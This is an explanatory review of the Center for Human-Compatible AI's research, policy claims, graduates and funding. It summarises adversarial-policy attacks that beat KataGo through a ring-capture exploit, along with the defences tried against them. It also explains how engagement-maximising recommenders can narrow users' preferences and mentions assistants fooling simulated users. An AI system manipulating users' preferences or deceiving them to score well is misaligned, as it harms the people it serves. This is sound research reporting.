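Laidlaw and his co-authors left language models to future work but sketched a method for them. The messages of a conversation would be the moves, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the user would gain nothing if the judge noticed.

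Others have since built parts of this. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, dropped the assumption of a fixed list of goals. Their assistant writes candidate goals in ordinary language during the conversation and ranks them as it learns more. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) takes a related approach to coding assistants, using a language model in place of the programmer.

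The most developed version appears in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026). A language model lists what a user might mean by an ambiguous request and weights each possibility. The system then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and asks it only if the estimated improvement in its next action is greater than a penalty for asking. On a household planning task, the system satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

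The system also often skipped the question when the user could easily correct a wrong answer. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when to ask, and they asked for less clarification as the researchers increased their reasoning effort. So stronger reasoning alone did not produce the behavior that CHAI's founders wanted. But the users were also language models, and the Overcooked study is a reason to expect smaller gains with people.

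Assistance games can still be solved exactly only in special cases. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identified a class of these games in which the human's first action can reveal the goal, which makes the rest of the game easy to solve. They demonstrated this on a simple block-building task.

In 2020, Russell planned to show that the new model produces better products. Six years later, that has yet to happen. Researchers have built a successful Minecraft assistant and a growing set of language-model prototypes, but none of these projects involved a commercial product. In 2025, Laidlaw and his co-authors still described RLHF as part of the dominant way to train general assistants. Russell's idea has influenced research well beyond Berkeley, with the 2026 work coming from Singapore, Oxford and Princeton.

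### Opponents that win by playing badly

All these experiments measure a system's average performance with partners who want it to succeed, whereas CHAI's work on robustness concerns the worst case.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked programs that controlled simulated robots in games such as sumo and penalty kicks. Other researchers had trained these programs by self-play for at least 680 million steps. The Berkeley team held each program fixed and trained an opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning.

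In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial policy won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over or lost its way. When the team hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, although it did worse against a normal blocker. The adversary therefore won by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically getting in its way. Unusual behavior alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

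Retraining the runner protected it against that adversary, but a second attack produced a new one that worked differently. However, in sumo, where falling over loses the game, adversaries did worse than normal opponents against two of three victims.

These robots were not very good at their games, so a stronger system might be harder to exploit. Gleave later moved to FAR AI, a nonprofit research institute, and tested this with researchers from MIT, Berkeley and elsewhere on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022), they trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's weights.

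The team's first adversary got KataGo to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The exploit was close to a technicality, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it, so the team repeated the attack against the patched program.

The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs.

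People can copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. Other players have since used the attack against several other programs. The human version transferred much better than the adversary itself, which won only 6% of games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it hadn't trained on.

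### Three defenses

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each: KataGo's continued training on such positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defense, and a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

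| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Positions the program examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gets the program to give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
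| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions. It was also easy to defend against any fixed attack. But the defenses did not generalize. A program that had trained on many rings still lost to a slightly different one, which a human would handle as easily as the others. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied set of attacks, or a different training method, might still solve the problem.

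### Whether the programs understand Go

In his 2023 report, Russell inferred that Go programs "do not really 'understand' Go in the traditional sense" and described the winning strategy as one that no human would fall for. The claim about humans is well supported, because amateurs beat the adversary and beginners can quickly learn the defense.

The first claim is too broad. The experiments show that these programs lack one concept, a general rule for when a ring of stones is in danger. Amateurs learn it easily, but the programs failed to learn it even from many examples. They still judge most other positions far better than any human. The fault seems to be partly localized. When Wang's team compared positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed or broke a ring, the network's activity diverged sharply in a few channels of one layer. Nobody has trained an adversary on millions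 of games against a frozen copy of a human professional, so it is unclear how many blind spots such a search would find in people.

Russell also connects the failure to deep learning. The vision transformer result fits that view, since it rules out one network design as the cause. But all the programs learned by self-play, and Tseng's team thinks this is a likely cause, because a program that plays only itself may never face play that exploits its weaknesses.

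It is safer to conclude only that very strong average play is poor evidence of reliability against an opponent who looks for weaknesses, and this still matters for CHAI's argument. The result provides little evidence about the standard model, however, because KataGo failed even though its objective, winning at Go, was specified correctly. A machine with the right uncertainty about human preferences could have similar weaknesses.

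### Recommenders that change their users

CHAI's researchers have also studied social media, Russell's main example of the standard model. They simulated how a recommender system could change its users and, separately, measured what one platform showed people.

The simulation study starts from a system's incentive to change a user's tastes. For example, a user might click on five posts a day but would click on eight if her tastes were narrower. Narrowing them takes a week of less appealing posts, during which she clicks on three a day. A system that maximizes today's clicks gains nothing by changing her tastes, but one that maximizes clicks over 30 days gets 205 if it changes them and 150 if it doesn't. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the engagement score counts clicks regardless of how the user came to make them.

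Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to check how a recommender would change users' preferences before a company deploys it. A model learns from past clicks how users' preferences change, then predicts how they would change under the new recommender. It also predicts how they would change if posts were chosen at random, which the researchers call "natural" shifts. The method penalizes the new recommender based on how much less engaging its posts would be to someone whose preferences had changed naturally.

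In simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove all users' preferences toward the same point. One trained for short-term engagement did the same to a lesser degree, so removing the long-term incentive doesn't remove the effect. A recommender trained with the penalty avoided most of the shift and still produced engagement. The random baseline is debatable, since nobody uses a random feed, and the penalty can also discourage harmless or welcome changes. More importantly, the simulated users' preferences followed a formula from earlier research. Carroll and his co-authors wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had "yet to be measured".

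### What Twitter's algorithm showed people

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter's algorithm with real users. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The team had registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance.

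The comparison with the newest tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. Earlier researchers often suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extreme channels, but later studies found that many viewers arrived through subscriptions and outside links.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety from the algorithm's tweets. The researchers had predicted the increase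 in happiness but expected the other three to fall.

Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose for them. Yet in Twitter's own randomized experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. This is good evidence for a central claim of CHAI's new model, that clicks are an unreliable guide to what people want.

Milli and colleagues also sorted the collected tweets by how much each user said they valued them. The resulting feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may have contained more content that agreed with the user's existing views. This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the new feed.

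The audit measured people's reactions to about twenty tweets on one platform, at one time, among online survey workers. It therefore doesn't confirm the preference shifts in the simulation, or Russell's claim that such systems have pushed society toward extremes. To test these stronger claims, researchers would have to change what people see for months and measure their views before and after.

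## Students, policy work, funding and outside assessments

Smitha Milli, who led the Twitter audit, later took a research job at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Russell counts his students' jobs among CHAI's results, along with its papers, workshops and advice to governments. These claims of influence are harder to check than a theorem, but a few can be settled from outside records.

### Where the graduates went

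Russell profiled four graduates in 2020 and listed four more in 2023. The table compares the jobs he reported for them with those listed in September 2026 on *Our People*, the staff and alumni page of CHAI's website.

| Graduate | Job in the progress report | Job on CHAI's website in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | Assistant professor, Stanford | Assistant professor, Stanford |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Assistant professor, Princeton | Assistant professor, Princeton |
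| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Assistant professor, MIT, from fall 2021 | Assistant professor, MIT |
| Rohin Shah | Research scientist, DeepMind | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Adam Gleave | FAR AI | Founder, FAR AI |
| Michael Dennis | DeepMind | Researcher, Google DeepMind |
| Paria Rashidinejad | Postdoc, Berkeley | Research fellow, CHAI |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Professor, Carnegie Mellon | Not among the alumni |

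The website lists 22 alumni, 15 of them former PhD students. Five of the 15 work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, and three are professors. Another five work at organizations devoted to AI safety. Gleave and Vael Gates are at FAR AI, Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Lawrence Chan is at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Daniel Filan is at MATS, which trains alignment researchers.

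Some entries are years old. Hadfield-Menell's biography still lists him as due to start at MIT in July 2021. The website lists "over 600" subscribers for Shah's AI alignment newsletter, although Russell reported more than 1,700 in 2020. Some of these people have probably been promoted or moved on, but Fisac was still publishing on assistance games from Princeton in 2026.

These jobs are excellent but are weak evidence of CHAI's own effect. Berkeley's PhD program in AI is very selective, and its graduates tend to do well whichever group they join. Several of these students had also made substantial progress before CHAI could have influenced them. Hadfield-Menell started his PhD in 2013, three years before the center opened. Sadigh came to CHAI from another lab and finished in 2017. Fisac's interest began with a course that Russell and Anca Dragan taught in spring 2016, a few months before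 the opening, so the credit belongs to the teachers, not the center. Shah did switch from programming languages to AI safety, but according to his biography he joined CHAI after becoming convinced that safety was important.

The graduates' research is more informative than where they work. In 2020, Russell and his staff counted 33 of Sadigh's 44 papers since July 2016, and 12 of Fisac's 21, as directly related to CHAI's goals. This self-assessment was generous, since one of their examples is a paper on relieving traffic congestion with self-driving cars. Hadfield-Menell's appointment is a better sign. As far as Russell knew, no major university had previously hired a professor after a job talk on misalignment and CHAI's new model.

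Russell also reported that more applicants to Berkeley's AI lab were mentioning CHAI in their statements. If so, CHAI's main contribution may have been to give students who already cared about safety a place to work on it, with advisers and funding, rather than to change what they chose to study. To find out, someone would have to compare CHAI's students with similar applicants who went elsewhere.

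### Workshops

CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved it online. The seventh workshop, in June 2023, had over 200 participants, and the tenth took place in June 2026. The attendance figures are roughly right where they can be compared with another source. *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, an assessment by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, lists 85 attendees for 2019 and puts the cost of an in-person workshop at about $1,000 per attendee.

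A little over half of the 2020 participants said they had significantly changed their work as a result. Russell doesn't give the wording of the question or the number of replies. CHAI also chose participants mainly on the recommendation of earlier ones, so they were a friendly audience. Attendance grew partly because the field did, especially after ChatGPT.

### Advice to governments

In its first four years, CHAI commented on the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI and on US guidance for regulating AI applications. Andrew Critch advised the Singapore prime minister's office. Russell listed the UN secretary-general and the CIA among those he had advised. He also cultivated contacts in China, hoping to help avoid an arms race, and CHAI invited 24 Chinese participants to its 2020 workshop.

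Much of this work concerned autonomous weapons, on which Russell made the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017). He connected these weapons to CHAI's main concern for two reasons. If governments can't restrict machines that decide to kill people, they may find it harder to restrict other AI. And if people do lose control of an AI system, large numbers of computer-controlled weapons would make the consequences worse.

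The 2023 list is more useful because it gives dates. It includes the British Foreign Office, 10 Downing Street, the US State Department, a House of Lords committee on autonomous weapons, and several meetings at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The introduction somewhat overstates this record. It says Russell engaged with members of Congress "including senate majority leader Charles Schumer", but the list shows a meeting with Schumer's staff. The only member of Congress it shows him meeting in person is Representative Bill Foster.

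Meetings show access to officials, who may not act on what they hear. The OECD work is one case where the text under discussion later changed. From January 2023, Russell met OECD officials several times about revising the organization's definition of AI. The OECD adopted a new definition that November, and the EU's AI Act has a very similar one. Many governments and experts contributed to the OECD definition, so it is unclear how much Russell influenced it.

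### Recommender systems in the EU's AI Act

Russell's boldest claim, in his 2023 report, is that his involvement was "instrumental in elevating recommender systems to 'high-risk'" in the AI Act. Companies that supply high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight, among other duties.

The Act was still a draft when he wrote this. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not list social media recommenders as high-risk. The European Parliament added them, for the largest platforms only, in the negotiating position it adopted in June 2023 after a committee vote in May. Parliament then negotiated the final text with the governments of the member states, and the high-risk list in the resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has no entry for recommender systems. The closest entry covers AI intended to influence elections or how people vote,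 which wouldn't normally include a feed designed to hold people's attention.

So the claim fits Parliament's draft but is false of the final law, and it was still uncorrected on CHAI's website two years after that law. Large platforms' recommenders do face EU rules, but mainly under the Digital Services Act, which requires the companies to assess the risks and offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The only evidence in Russell's report that he contributed to Parliament's amendment is a line about "multiple calls" with members of Parliament and Commission negotiators, with no names or proposed wording. He may well have helped, since he had been arguing for what the amendment proposed.

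### What the Supreme Court decided

The other claim concerns a brief to the US Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*. Relatives of a student who died in the 2015 Paris attacks had sued Google because YouTube recommended Islamic State videos. The question was whether Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, also covers the websites' own recommendations.

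Jonathan Stray of CHAI filed the brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology and several scholars. They argued against treating "targeted recommendations" as a separate legal category, saying it would discourage companies from inventing better algorithms, including safer ones. In their view, a platform's liability should depend on whether it contributed to harm, whatever kind of algorithm it used.

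According to the 2023 report, lawyers or justices cited the brief in oral argument, and the Court "ultimately agreed" that making platforms liable for their users' speech was the wrong way to regulate AI in media. The Court did not decide that question. On May 18, 2023, it declined to rule on Section 230 and sent the case back to the lower court, because little of the complaint seemed to survive *Twitter v. Taamneh*, decided the same day. In that case, the justices unanimously held that the relatives of another victim had not shown, as the anti-terrorism law requires, that the platforms knowingly gave substantial help to the attack.

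The platforms won both cases, which is presumably what the summary meant. But the Court expressed no view on how to regulate AI and did not decide the Section 230 question. The summary doesn't match the brief very well either, since Stray and his colleagues wanted platforms to be liable for some harms. *Taamneh* is closer to their position in one respect, because the justices looked at what the platforms had done and gave recommendation algorithms no special status. However, the justices required far more for liability than a contribution to harm.

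### Certification before release

By 2026, Russell was also president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and his message had become blunter. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his concern that regulators were falling behind while companies raced each other. In an interview about India's AI summit, he told NDTV that the heads of AI companies privately say they wish they could stop. One had told him the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because governments would then regulate. Nobody can check a private remark by an unnamed executive, but Russell pointed out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had publicly said he wished he could stop.

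In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on their risks could keep up. Russell objected in *The Guardian*. According to InternetUA's summary of the article, he thinks safety requirements shouldn't depend on how much time a slowdown provides. A new aircraft enters service after it passes its tests and a government certifies it, even if that takes more than a year, and he wants the same for AI. He repeated the call for mandatory state certification in October. He also noted that Amodei's essay includes a form of certification, since it would require safety certificates for models that reach a given level of capability.

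Russell objects to a delay with no standard at the end of it, but not to all delay. In 2023 he publicly supported a moratorium on giant AI experiments.

He proposes limiting the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems to about one in 100 million per year. He says some company leaders estimate the risk at one in ten or one in five. Testing alone can't establish that the risk is as low as he proposes. If a system runs for *N* years without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its annual failure rate is below about 3/*N*. Showing a rate below one in 100 million would take some 300 million years of failure-free operation, or the same total spread over many identical systems.

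Aircraft engineers get around this by calculating from the known failure rates of parts. Nobody can do that for a neural network, which, as Russell wrote in 2023, works "according to unknown principles". Russell would presumably reply that this is the developers' problem, and that a company that can't show its system is safe shouldn't release it. That position is coherent, but it amounts to a ban on the most capable systems until somebody finds a new method of proof. CHAI's theorems don't provide one yet, because no inspector could verify a machine's prior.

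Certification also covers only the version of a model that the inspectors saw, and anyone can download an open-weight model and change it. In November, Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that such models could within a year be as dangerous as handing weapons to billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). Users could remove the safeguards and get help with making biological weapons. He suggests that manufacturers build a permanent security lock into chips. This wouldn't affect chips already in use, and somebody would still have to decide which programs the lock allows.

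### Grants

CHAI could spend years on an unfashionable theory because it had patient donors, especially Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

| Grant | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Launch of CHAI |
| Berkeley, November 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | Research by students and postdocs |
| Berkeley, 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | More research and student training |
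| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, after January 2019 | $705,000 | 2 years | Machine learning researchers for one year, other support for CHAI for two |

The four grants total $18.4 million. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* describes the small 2019 grant as a supplement to the first. The renewal raised the yearly amount from $1.1 million to $2.4 million. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, Open Philanthropy updated the figure in April 2024, so it may differ from the amount originally agreed.

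The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a nonprofit that hires people to work with university groups. Russell's assistant, for example, works at CHAI but is a BERI employee. Open Philanthropy had already supported BERI in July 2017 and January 2019, so the total funding for CHAI's benefit is probably somewhat higher.

A five-year grant from 2021 runs out in 2026. CHAI's size from now on depends on a renewal or on other donors.

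### An assessment that leans on the funder

Founders Pledge recommended CHAI to its donors around 2020 or 2021 as one of the best opportunities for people concerned about AI safety. It praised the research, the training of students and Russell's standing in the field. Its most persuasive argument is that a center at a leading university, directed by the co-author of the standard AI textbook, made catastrophic risk from AI easier to take seriously when many researchers still regarded it as a fringe topic. CHAI's record of publishing at mainstream conferences supports this argument.

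The assessment is a much weaker independent check than it appears, though. Founders Pledge relied on research by current and former Open Philanthropy staff. On technical work, it deferred to Daniel Dewey, who was also the investigator for Open Philanthropy's $705,000 grant to BERI. Dewey judged only that there was "some evidence" of a positive effect on the growth of the field, and that judgment comes from a set of suggestions to donors from 2017, when CHAI was about a year old. Founders Pledge disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made unrelated grants to it.

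Founders Pledge's write-up refers readers to the progress report for CHAI's achievements and closes with a message from CHAI's leaders that repeats several paragraphs of the 2020 report nearly word for word. It neither estimates what a further donation would achieve nor criticizes CHAI's research.

Founders Pledge also misstates the central result. It credits CHAI with a proof that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning leads to AI systems that are "necessarily deferential to humans", but the proof covers only the off-switch game and has exceptions, as Russell acknowledged in the 2020 report.
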